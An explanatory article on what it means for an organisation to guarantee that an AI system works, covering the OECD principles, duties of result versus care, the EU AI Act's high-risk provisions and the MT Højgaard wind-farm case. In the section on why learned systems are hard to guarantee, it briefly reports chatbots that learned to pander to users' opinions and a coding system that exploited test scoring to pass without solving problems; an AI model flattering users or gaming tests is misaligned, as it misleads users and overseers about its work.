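# How an organisation can guarantee that an AI system works properly, and how the guarantee is checked

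## What it means to guarantee that an AI system works

A guarantee that an AI system works is a commitment by an organisation that the system will perform as promised, and that the organisation will answer for it if the system does not. The term "AI system" covers a good deal. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A credit-scoring model falls under that definition, and so does a chatbot. (The OECD, in full the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a forum in which 38 governments coordinate policy.)

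Two kinds of organisation can give such a guarantee. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. One organisation can be both, like a bank that sells its fraud-detection software to other banks and also runs it on its own accounts. In a hypothetical example, a company that sells a tool for drafting discharge summaries is the provider, and a hospital that uses the tool to write these letters to patients' family doctors when patients go home is the deployer.

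### "Proper functioning" in the OECD's Principle 1.5

The OECD's Council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. Principle 1.5 makes "AI actors" accountable for "the proper functioning of AI systems". A 2024 revision expanded the passages on traceability and risk management and moved them into this principle, so AI actors should now also keep their data, processes and decisions traceable and manage risk in every phase of a system's life. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, not a law, and governments are expected only to do their best to carry it out.

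The OECD's commentary page *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes "accountable" from "liable", which refers to adverse legal consequences. Accountability here means that organisations are expected to ensure that a system works properly throughout its life and to show that it does, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing an audit.

How much an organisation must do depends on its role, the context and the state of the art, and these qualifiers leave most of the hard questions open. AI actors are all those with an active role in a system's lifecycle, including whoever deploys or operates it. Suppose the illustrative discharge tool gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner because the underlying language model copied an outdated figure from the patient's record. The provider never tested the tool on records with two conflicting doses, and the doctor signed the letter without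 reading it. Principle 1.5 makes the model's developer, the provider and the hospital all accountable, but it contains no method for dividing the blame among them.

Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on the context. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Unlike the assistant's work, the autonomous system's work takes effect without a person reviewing it first.

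The state of the art is the vaguest of the qualifiers. If nobody can build a language model that never invents a fact, a provider can argue that a tool that occasionally invents one is still functioning properly. A critic would reply that nobody should sell such a tool for medical letters. The wording seems to permit either reading. The standard also changes, so an unmodified system that met it two years ago may not meet it today.

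Principle 1.4 comes closest to a definition. Under this principle, AI systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. A provider therefore cannot limit its guarantee to clean inputs and users who use the system as intended. But "appropriately" still needs a standard to measure against, just as "proper" does.

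### Four meanings of "works properly"

People who disagree about whether a system works often have different yardsticks in mind, and there are at least four.

An AI system may work in the sense that it meets its specification, or in the sense that it suits its purpose. A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a third party to judge whether the system met it. The purpose that matters for a guarantee is usually the intended purpose, the use for which the provider says it made the system, though users often find other uses. Ferrario (2025) notes in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that philosophers disagree about whether an artefact gets its function from its designers' intentions or from its users' practices and goals. If nurses start using the illustrative discharge tool to answer patients' questions by telephone, they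 and the provider could disagree in good faith about what the tool is for.

A third standard is whether the system keeps working when conditions vary. Rabanser and colleagues divide this into consistency, where a system behaves the same way when someone reruns it on the same task, and robustness, where it holds up when a user rephrases the request or a connected service fails. No system holds up under all conditions, so a guarantee has to specify the ones it covers: the inputs, users, places and circumstances. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim means nothing unless it states these operating conditions. They say it also needs a definition of failure and documented evidence, and that average accuracy on a benchmark provides neither the operating conditions nor the definition of failure.

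Finally, "works" can mean that the system does no unacceptable harm. Averages can hide rare but severe harm. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise score well. A system can also do harm while giving a correct final answer, and Pan and colleagues count a privacy breach or an unauthorised action as a failure even in that case.

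The illustrative discharge tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose its specification requires every letter to list the diagnosis, the current medicines and the date of the next appointment, all matching the hospital record, and the tool does this without error. The family doctor most needs to know which medicines the hospital stopped and why, but the specification does not require that. The tool therefore meets its specification but does not suit its purpose, and a patient may be harmed by resuming a discontinued drug.

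### Duty of result and duty of care

Whichever meaning an organisation adopts, it can promise either the outcome or a competent effort to achieve it. Under a duty of result, the organisation is in breach if the promised outcome is missing, however careful it was. Under a duty of care, it must take the steps a competent organisation would take, and it can meet that duty even when the outcome is bad.

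Contract lawyers have long used this distinction. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, distinguishes a "duty to achieve a specific result" from a "duty of best efforts" in its principles for international contracts. Fontaine (1993), in *Unidroit Principles for International Contracts*, a draft commentary on an earlier version, gives the example of a distributor who promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000. The distributor has broken the contract, and only an event beyond its control could excuse it. If it had promised only its best efforts to expand sales, a judge would have to consider what a reasonable distributor of that size in that market would have done.

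When a contract is unclear about which duty it imposes, UNIDROIT lists four factors to weigh, among others: how the contract words the obligation, the price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. Fontaine illustrates the third factor, risk, with a space agency that promises to put a satellite into orbit when 22% of past launches have failed. Nobody can expect the agency to guarantee success, so it owes only the diligence appropriate to such launches, given current technology. By contrast, a firm that promises twenty tons of steel on 30 June has a duty to deliver that amount on that date.

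Two of the factors suggest that an AI system is more like the satellite than the steel. Learned systems normally make some errors, and the deployer influences the outcome through the inputs it supplies and the checks it makes. But a 22% failure rate is an easy case, and Fontaine's examples do not help classify a system that errs one time in five hundred. Wording and price can also override the technical facts. A provider that writes "will" instead of "will try to", and charges accordingly, may have promised a result whatever the risk. The OECD's principle has elements of both kinds of duty. "Accountable for the proper functioning" sounds like a duty of result, while "consistent with the state of the art" is very nearly the test that Fontaine applies to the space agency.

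An organisation under a duty of result can be liable for a failure even if it worked carefully. In *MT Højgaard A/S (Respondent) v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg* (2017), the UK Supreme Court decided who should bear repair costs of €26.25 million after the foundations of two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth failed shortly after completion. The contractor MT Højgaard had designed and installed them. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Breach of contract despite absence of negligence*, the trial court accepted that the contractor had worked with appropriate skill and had followed a technical standard, J101. The standard contained an error, but the court still held the contractor liable because the foundations were not fit for their purpose. The Court of Appeal reversed that judgment in 2015, and the Supreme Court restored it. Keating Chambers (2017), in a case note named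 after the case, explain that the Supreme Court read the contract as an obligation to achieve foundations that would last 20 years. An AI provider that promises an outcome could likewise be liable for a failure even if it followed a published standard exactly.

One contract can include both a duty to use best efforts and a duty to achieve a result. In Fontaine's example, a repair firm owes best efforts on the overall quality of the repair and a definite result on the replacement of certain parts. The provider of the illustrative discharge tool might promise that the tool will never send a letter without a doctor's signature, and promise only competent care over the prose. It could also promise a maximum error rate as a result, such as no more than one omitted medicine per thousand letters under stated operating conditions. Careful work would not excuse exceeding that rate, but errors within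 it are allowed.

### Verification, validation and assurance

Before an organisation guarantees a system, it will want to know whether the guarantee is true, and engineers divide that question in two. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification describes what users and affected people need. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on discussion among more than 100 participants from 11 countries, phrases verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" An inspector who compared the wind farm foundations only with J101 would presumably have passed them, because the mistake was in J101 itself and only validation could have found it.

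Assurance is the evidence and argument, from both kinds of checking, that justify confidence in a claim about a system. A guarantee is a commitment by someone who will take responsibility if the system fails. Either can exist without the other. A company can offer a refund on a product it has never tested, and a university laboratory can publish excellent evidence about a system while owing its users nothing. Researchers also speak of a mathematical guarantee, which is a proof that a system meets its specification, either always or with a known probability. Such a proof is a strong form of verification, but it cannot show that the specification was the right one.

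### Why learned systems are harder to guarantee

All of this applies to a lift or a payroll program as well. AI systems that learn from data add difficulties of their own.

Modern AI systems get their behaviour from data and training, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. When a payroll program miscalculates overtime, someone can usually find the faulty line, correct it, and work out what else the correction affects. The developers of a language model choose the training data and method, and the training process then sets the model's internal numbers, which nobody reads as rules. Pan and colleagues contrast this with the expert systems of earlier decades, whose inference rules anyone could inspect. A current model may write out its reasoning, but that account may not accurately describe the process that produced the answer. The effects of changes are also hard to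 contain. Retraining alters the system itself, and Pan and colleagues hold that a new model, prompt or connected tool may invalidate evidence gathered on the previous configuration.

No one can write a complete specification for much of what people want from these systems, either. Ordinary software also has incomplete specifications, but a programmer fills the gaps using common sense, whereas in a learned system training fills them, sometimes badly. Song and colleagues cite chatbots that were trained to give answers users approve of and learned to pander to each user's opinions. They also cite a system that exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored to pass the tests without solving the problems. Some boundaries cannot be defined at all, because the same laboratory protocol can serve a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to build a weapon, and because people disagree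 about what a system should do.

Errors in learned systems are also statistical. A model that answers a question correctly may answer it wrongly on the next attempt, and a score from a single attempt hides this. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the effect on 18 recent models with 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. They collected six answers to each question. If *c* of *n* answers are right, the chance that *k* answers drawn at random from them are all right is

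C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Take a question on which a model gave five right answers out of six. Its single-try score is 83%. Draw four of the six answers, and the chance that at least one is right is 100%, while the chance that all four are right is 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct answers to each of the four variants in a family, sixteen in all, the average fell to 85.8%. The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday work. Nor are they a reason to rank the models below people, since individual human raters correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family. The result does mean that a buyer cannot tell from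 a score of 97% whether the model fails the same 3% of questions every time, which a deployer could learn to avoid, or may fail any question now and then.

Rabanser and colleagues found a similar gap in agents. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, and turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where the settings allowed it. Outcomes still varied from run to run. Many models handled simulated technical faults well but did worse when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only a little. This evidence comes from two benchmarks, and reliability improved moderately on one of them, a simulation of customer service.

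Statistical failure does not by itself rule out a guarantee. Manufacturers of physical parts have dealt with it for generations, and when parts fail independently, they can often multiply the failure rates to find how often the parts will fail together. If a part and its backup each fail once in a hundred cases, both fail together once in ten thousand. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their failure rates can't be multiplied this way. A second copy of the model behind the illustrative discharge tool might overlook the same omission that the first copy made.

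General-purpose models are also hard to validate because they have no single intended purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition of validation from the quality standard ISO 9000, which refers to the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". A model that drafts letters, writes code and gives cooking advice has no such use to be validated against. A provider that builds the model into a product for one job can specify the job and the operating conditions that a guarantee would cover. The model's developer can vouch for narrower properties, but can hardly vouch for the model's fitness for uses that others have yet to invent.

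To guarantee that an AI system works, an organisation must first establish its duties under any contract or statute, such as the EU's AI Act. It must then turn its broad promises into checkable claims and a written specification. Next it gathers evidence from tests and proofs, uses that evidence to argue that the claims are true, and lets others examine the argument. After release, it must keep the evidence up to date and be ready to pay when the system fails.

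## Establishing which duties apply

One AI system can place an organisation under several duties at once. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model must comply with a statute, its financial supervisor's rules for models, and its contract with the vendor. Its duties under each depend on how it uses the model and on whether the law treats it as a deployer or a provider. They also depend on the date, because some of the strictest duties are already law but do not yet apply.

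The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest statute of this kind. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act binds every provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. So a Canadian company that sells an AI system to a hospital in Lyon has to comply.

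### High-risk systems

The Act sorts AI systems by risk, into four tiers according to Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026). The top tier covers banned uses, such as social scoring by governments. Chatbots belong to a tier with light duties, chiefly to tell people they are dealing with a machine. The Act sets almost no mandatory requirements for most software, from spam filters to video games. Nearly all the duties that concern whether a system works fall on the high-risk tier.

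An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sifting job applications is one such use. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before it is sold.

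In July 2026, lawmakers narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude components that only add convenience, assist the user or improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the amending law, shows this change.

A human reviewer does not keep an AI system out of the high-risk tier, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm blog post, quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after the 2 February deadline.

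The illustrative discharge tool could be high-risk or not, depending on what its provider intends it to do. If the provider intends it only to rearrange text that clinicians have already written, it is probably not a medical device and probably not high-risk. If the provider also intends it to warn of dangerous combinations of medicines, EU device law would treat it as software that informs treatment. An outside body would normally have to assess it, and that would make it high-risk. The doctor's signature on each letter would not change this. Because the statement of intended purpose can determine whether most of the Act applies, a provider should settle it before doing anything else.

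High-risk products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I are largely outside the Act. These laws cover aviation, among other things, and since July 2026 also machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to these products, and the substance of its requirements applies only once the Commission writes it into the sector's own rules. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the Act applies alongside the sector's law. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the sector's law already protects people equally well, so that the matching duties in the Act can cease to apply.

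### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. As of December 2026, the articles described below do not yet bind any provider or deployer.

The European Union gave its reasons in the regulation's preamble. The technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, and so was the official guidance. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs more than lawmakers thought justified.

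The Commission first proposed that the duties start only once standards and guidance were available. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, recounts that Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. Providers can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the duties will start anyway and each provider will have to work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires.

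Systems already on sale get a further concession. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. This suits a product like an X-ray machine, whose design stays fixed for years. An AI provider may replace the underlying language model every few months, and each replacement could end the exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption is therefore assuming that its product will not need much improvement. The preamble has no test for telling a significant change from a minor one.

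### What a provider owes

The provider's duties are in Article 16. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 16*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists twelve. The broadest is to "ensure" that the system complies with the Act's technical requirements, which include the articles on risk management and accuracy. The more clerical duties include putting the provider's name and address on the system or its packaging, keeping the documentation and automatic logs, and registering the system where the Act requires it. Before sale, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its legal requirements. The provider must also demonstrate that the system complies if an authority makes a reasoned request, so a provider with no records is in breach even if its system works well.

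Article 9 governs risk management. On the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, the process has four steps:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate those risks, and also the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- add any risks that emerge from data gathered after release;
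- adopt measures that address the risks identified.

The provider repeats these steps throughout the system's life. It must also test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. A provider that runs its tests first and then chooses a threshold of 94% has not met this requirement, even if 94% is sensible.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring that a system "works" in the everyday sense. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. Whoever writes the specification decides what level is appropriate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, the provider must also declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. A buyer or an authority can then check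 the system against the declared figures.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, which consists of written policies and procedures for areas such as design control, testing, data handling and managers' responsibilities. It is meant to make good work repeatable, so that compliance does not depend on one careful engineer. The provider may scale the quality management system to the size of its organisation, and a July 2026 amendment specifically mentions start-ups and other smaller companies. The provider must still be as rigorous as the AI system's compliance requires, so a start-up with nine employees may keep shorter procedures only if its product is no less safe.

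### What a deployer owes

A deployer's duties concern how it uses the system. Article 26, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires a deployer to take appropriate measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. An employer must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace.

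The deployer must also ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls them. Suppose the illustrative discharge tool is high-risk, and the hospital's records often contain two conflicting doses of the same drug. The hospital would be responsible for those records because it controls them. Article 9 would also require the provider to plan for conflicting records, since they are foreseeable in a hospital. The two duties overlap, and the Act does not reduce either because of the other.

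Organisations owe most of these duties to public authorities, which can inspect and penalise them. They owe some to particular people: a provider must give the deployer usable instructions, and a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about individuals must tell those individuals that it is doing so. Someone who believes that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation, which depends on contract and liability law.

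### How an integrator becomes a provider

Many organisations build on systems that others have made. An integrator combines a bought-in model with its own data, instructions and software. Even if it thinks of itself as a customer, Article 25 can make it a provider, with all twelve duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three situations in which a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else becomes a provider.

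One way an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market is by putting its own name or trademark on it. If the discharge tool in our example was high-risk and the hospital sold it to other hospitals under its own brand, the hospital would become the provider. The hospital and the original provider may agree in a contract to divide the obligations differently. Article 25 mentions such agreements only for rebranding.

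An organisation also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Broadly, a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Retraining a credit-scoring model on a new country's customers might qualify. CERRE points out that AI systems change frequently. In mid-2026, the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, was still preparing guidance on this provision. Data Protection Report considers that an organisation generally cannot become the provider this way by modifying an off-the-shelf tool with a specific function.

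A change of purpose probably catches the most organisations by surprise. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk, but if a company's personnel department sets up an agent on top of it to sift job applications, the purpose becomes high-risk and the company becomes a provider. Data Protection Report gives this example. The company must then run a risk management system and complete a conformity assessment for a model it did not train and cannot inspect, even if it wrote only a page of instructions.

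The Act requires the original provider to cooperate with such a company, although it no longer counts as the provider of that specific system. Since July 2026, this duty has expressly included handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A model developer can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use, and an integrator that ignores that sentence takes on all of a provider's duties with no right to the developer's cooperation.

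Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its components, including general-purpose models. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how this would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer. A developer that has ruled out high-risk uses would presumably refuse to sign. An integrator should obtain the agreement before it builds anything, because it will have little bargaining power afterwards.

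*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. These labels are useful for describing roles, but a company's duties under the Act depend on what it does. A company may be the deployer of its translation software and later also become the provider of a recruitment agent.

### Does "shall ensure" mean a duty of result?

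Article 16 obliges the provider to "ensure" that its system complies with the requirements. The article does not mention effort or diligence, so on its face this is a duty of result, and a provider whose system falls short has breached it even if the provider tried hard to comply.

The wording for deployers is softer. They must "take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure" that they follow the instructions. A deployer can take appropriate measures and still have an employee who ignores the instructions. The contrast suggests the drafters knew the difference between requiring an outcome and requiring steps towards it.

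An amendment of July 2026 strengthens this reading. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union concluded that this obligation was too strict for some kinds of organisation and burdened small firms in particular. The new Article 4 requires only measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, and it explicitly does not require anyone to "guarantee any specific level" of it. The amendment kept the word "ensure" in Article 16. Lawmakers would have had less reason to remove the word from Article 4 if they had thought it required only effort.

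But the outcome the provider must ensure is compliance with Articles 9 and 15 and the related articles, and much of what they require is itself a matter of care. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and systems that are "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. Article 9 covers only "reasonably foreseeable" risks in intended use, and only those that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. It requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", without specifying who decides this. A single wrong output does not breach any of these provisions.

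The duty strictly requires the provider to take certain steps but leaves some flexibility in how it carries them out. If the illustrative discharge tool is high-risk and leaves a blood thinner out of a letter, that omission alone would not put the provider in breach. The provider would be in breach if it had never considered omitted medicines as a risk, or had set no threshold for them before testing. It would also have trouble if its instructions declared one omission per thousand letters and the true rate under the stated operating conditions was five. Having prepared the figure carefully would be a weak defence, because Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the declared level would be wrong. A declared figure is perhaps the closest the Act comes to a duty of result about performance. No court has tested this reading, and none can until the duties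 apply.

Some of the Act's requirements are duties of result, which a provider either meets or does not. Completing the conformity assessment before sale is one, and keeping the logs is another. To find out how strictly the Act binds it, an organisation has to check each requirement separately.

### How much risk is acceptable

The hardest phrase to apply is "judged to be acceptable". Teichmann interprets it using a principle from industrial safety law, that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". This means an organisation keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. He also notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

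Two other readings are possible. An ordinary cost–benefit test would require a measure only if it prevents more harm than it costs. A much stricter reading relies on another part of Article 9, which requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through adequate design "in as far as technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost.

The choice matters even in a simple case. An extra check on the illustrative discharge tool might cost €100,000 a year and prevent harm worth €60,000 a year. The cost–benefit test would not require it. The industrial safety principle probably would, because a cost less than twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The feasibility reading would require the check at any price, as long as engineers could build it.

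The Act's drafting history is evidence against the strictest reading. The Commission's 2021 draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* for a standard of reasonableness instead. The final text dropped "as far as possible" and added "reasonably" in two places, though not in the sentence about acceptable risk. It also refers to "appropriate" measures, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring cost. The Act does not settle whether an ordinary cost–benefit test or Teichmann's stricter one applies. A provider that plans for the stricter test will be safe under both, and it should record why it rejected each measure.

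The Act also does not settle whether a very useful system may carry more risk than a trivial one. EU medical device law expressly requires risk to be weighed against benefit to the patient, but Article 9 of the Act does not mention benefit. A provider of diagnostic software can therefore cite the lives its product saves under device law, but cannot be sure that this argument will count under the AI Act.

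### When a contract promises the result

A contract can be much stricter, as the wind farm case shows. The dispute in the UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017) depended on two sentences in a technical document attached to the contract. One required the contractor to prepare its design according to the J101 standard. The other stated that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement".

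J101 contained a formula for the strength of the grouted joints that hold the upper part of each foundation to the pile below. One value in the formula was wrong by a factor of about ten, which made the joints look much stronger than they were. The contractor applied the formula as printed. Det Norske Veritas, which had published J101, was also the independent body that certified the design, and it approved the work. The joints began to slip in April 2010, about fourteen months after completion.

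In the Supreme Court, the contractor argued that the two sentences contradicted each other, since a design that followed J101 could not last 20 years. Lord Neuberger, with whom the other judges agreed, disagreed. The document described its requirements as minimum requirements and made the contractor responsible for finding out where the work needed something more rigorous. J101 was therefore a minimum standard, and the contractor was free to build stronger joints. Lord Neuberger added that he would have reached the same conclusion without those provisions in the document.

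He also drew on much older cases. In one from 1885, a shipbuilder had promised a vessel that could carry 1,800 tons, built to a model that the customer had approved. A Scottish court held the builder liable even though no ship built to that model could carry that much. According to the UK Supreme Court, such cases show that courts generally hold a contractor to the performance it promised even if the customer chose the design, so a contractor that agrees to both takes the risk that the design cannot deliver the performance.

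The contractor also argued that such a heavy obligation would not be "tucked away" in a technical document. The Court of Appeal had agreed, and called the sentence "too slender a thread" to support a 20-year promise. The Supreme Court held that the contract had made the technical document binding, and that judges should not disregard the clear meaning of a sentence because of where it appears. This matters to AI providers because performance figures for software usually appear in a technical annex, which engineers write and lawyers may not read closely.

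The judgment also deals with an objection that applies to AI with full force: nobody can ensure that a structure in the sea will survive for 20 years, just as nobody can ensure that a language model will never err. Lord Neuberger's answer was that J101 itself quantified the risk. It aimed at an annual probability of failure between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. If the promise concerned the design of the foundations rather than their actual survival, he thought, that risk formed part of the promise. With a constant annual probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in 20 years is

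1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰,

which comes to about one in 500 at the upper end of the range and one in 5,000 at the lower end. "Ensure" would then mean that the designer had brought the chance of early failure down to that level. He left open whether this was the right reading, because the contractor had broken the promise on either view.

An AI contract can use the same approach by promising a maximum error rate, such as one omitted medicine per thousand letters in the discharge tool example. If the hospital had insisted on a particular language model that could not reach that rate, an English court would probably still hold the provider to its promise. A prudent provider would test the model before signing, or limit the promise to the parts of the system it chose.

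The case is a limited guide. It concerns one badly drafted English contract, and Lord Neuberger stressed that each case depends on its own facts. He accepted that in some contracts the performance promise may cover only the parts of the design that the customer did not prescribe. The contract also barred most claims for defects that appeared more than 24 months after handover, so the 20-year promise gave the customer much less protection than it seemed to. Most importantly, the case does not govern the AI Act, which presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard. A provider that follows a faulty standard could therefore satisfy the regulator and still owe the buyer the full cost of repair.

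### How other sectors set the duty

Several sectors decided what it means for a risky product to work long before they had to deal with AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, including AI software that qualifies as a device. For the riskiest devices, the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For most of the other devices the FDA reviews, the manufacturer need only show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 instead requires devices to perform as their manufacturer intended. An independent assessor designated by a member state, called a notified body, must examine the evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices.

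The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new category of legal person, the "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how a vehicle drives itself. This is typically the vehicle's manufacturer or the developer of its software. The Act requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

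European rules for large aeroplanes require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be extremely improbable, which in practice means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can show by testing alone that a neural network meets this limit, because the test flights would take longer than any programme could last. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and rely heavily on evidence about how the developer prepared the data and trained the model.

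Armed forces mostly regulate themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, issued in November 2024, puts into practice ethical principles that include a requirement for AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and that they function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

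Banks have managed "model risk", the danger of acting on a model that is wrong or misused, since long before language models. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, set out its expectations in statement SS1/23.

| Sector and rule | Who owes the duty | Performance standard | Form of proof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US (FDA) | Manufacturer | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence to a device on sale | Submission to the FDA with test data and, where needed, clinical data | In force; revised quality-system rule applies since February 2026 |
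| Medical devices, EU (Regulation of 2017) | Manufacturer | Performance the manufacturer intended, with risks acceptable when weighed against benefits | Technical file and clinical evaluation; notified-body certificate for most devices | In force; AI Act duties for high-risk devices follow on 2 August 2028 |
| Automated driving, UK (Act of 2024) | Authorised self-driving entity | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Government authorisation after a self-driving test | Law since May 2024; government timetable puts full operation in the second half of 2027 |
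| Aviation, EU (EASA proposals) | Organisation seeking approval | Existing safety targets, plus proposed requirements for trustworthy AI | Evidence on data, training, testing and human use, for EASA's approval | Proposed November 2025; consultation ran until February 2026 |
| Defence, UK (JSP 936) | Ministry of Defence bodies and their staff | Demonstrably reliable, robust and secure | Assurance evidence and ethical-risk assessment throughout the system's life | Issued November 2024 |
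| Weapons, US (Directive 3000.09) | Military departments and commanders | Functions as anticipated in realistic conditions; appropriate human judgement over force | Verification, validation and realistic testing; senior review for some weapons before development and again before fielding | Reissued January 2023 |
| Banking, UK (PRA SS1/23) | The bank, with a named senior manager | No fixed level; the model must suit its use | Model inventory, documentation and independent validation | In effect since May 2024 |

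The standards differ most in what they compare a system with. UK driving law compares it with a human driver, and the FDA's easier route compares it with an older device, which may not have been very good. EU device law compares it with the manufacturer's own statement of intended performance. A manufacturer can lighten that duty by promising less, but a device with modest benefits must then have modest risks.

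The PRA sets no minimum level of performance for models. A bank may use a model that predicts poorly, provided that it knows how poorly, limits the model's use accordingly and has someone independent check the work. These duties fall on the bank even when a vendor built the model. Under the AI Act, the vendor of a credit-scoring system would owe most of the duties as provider, and a bank that deploys the system would owe fewer. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a financial institution that follows the governance rules of EU financial law also counts as having met the Act's monitoring duty.

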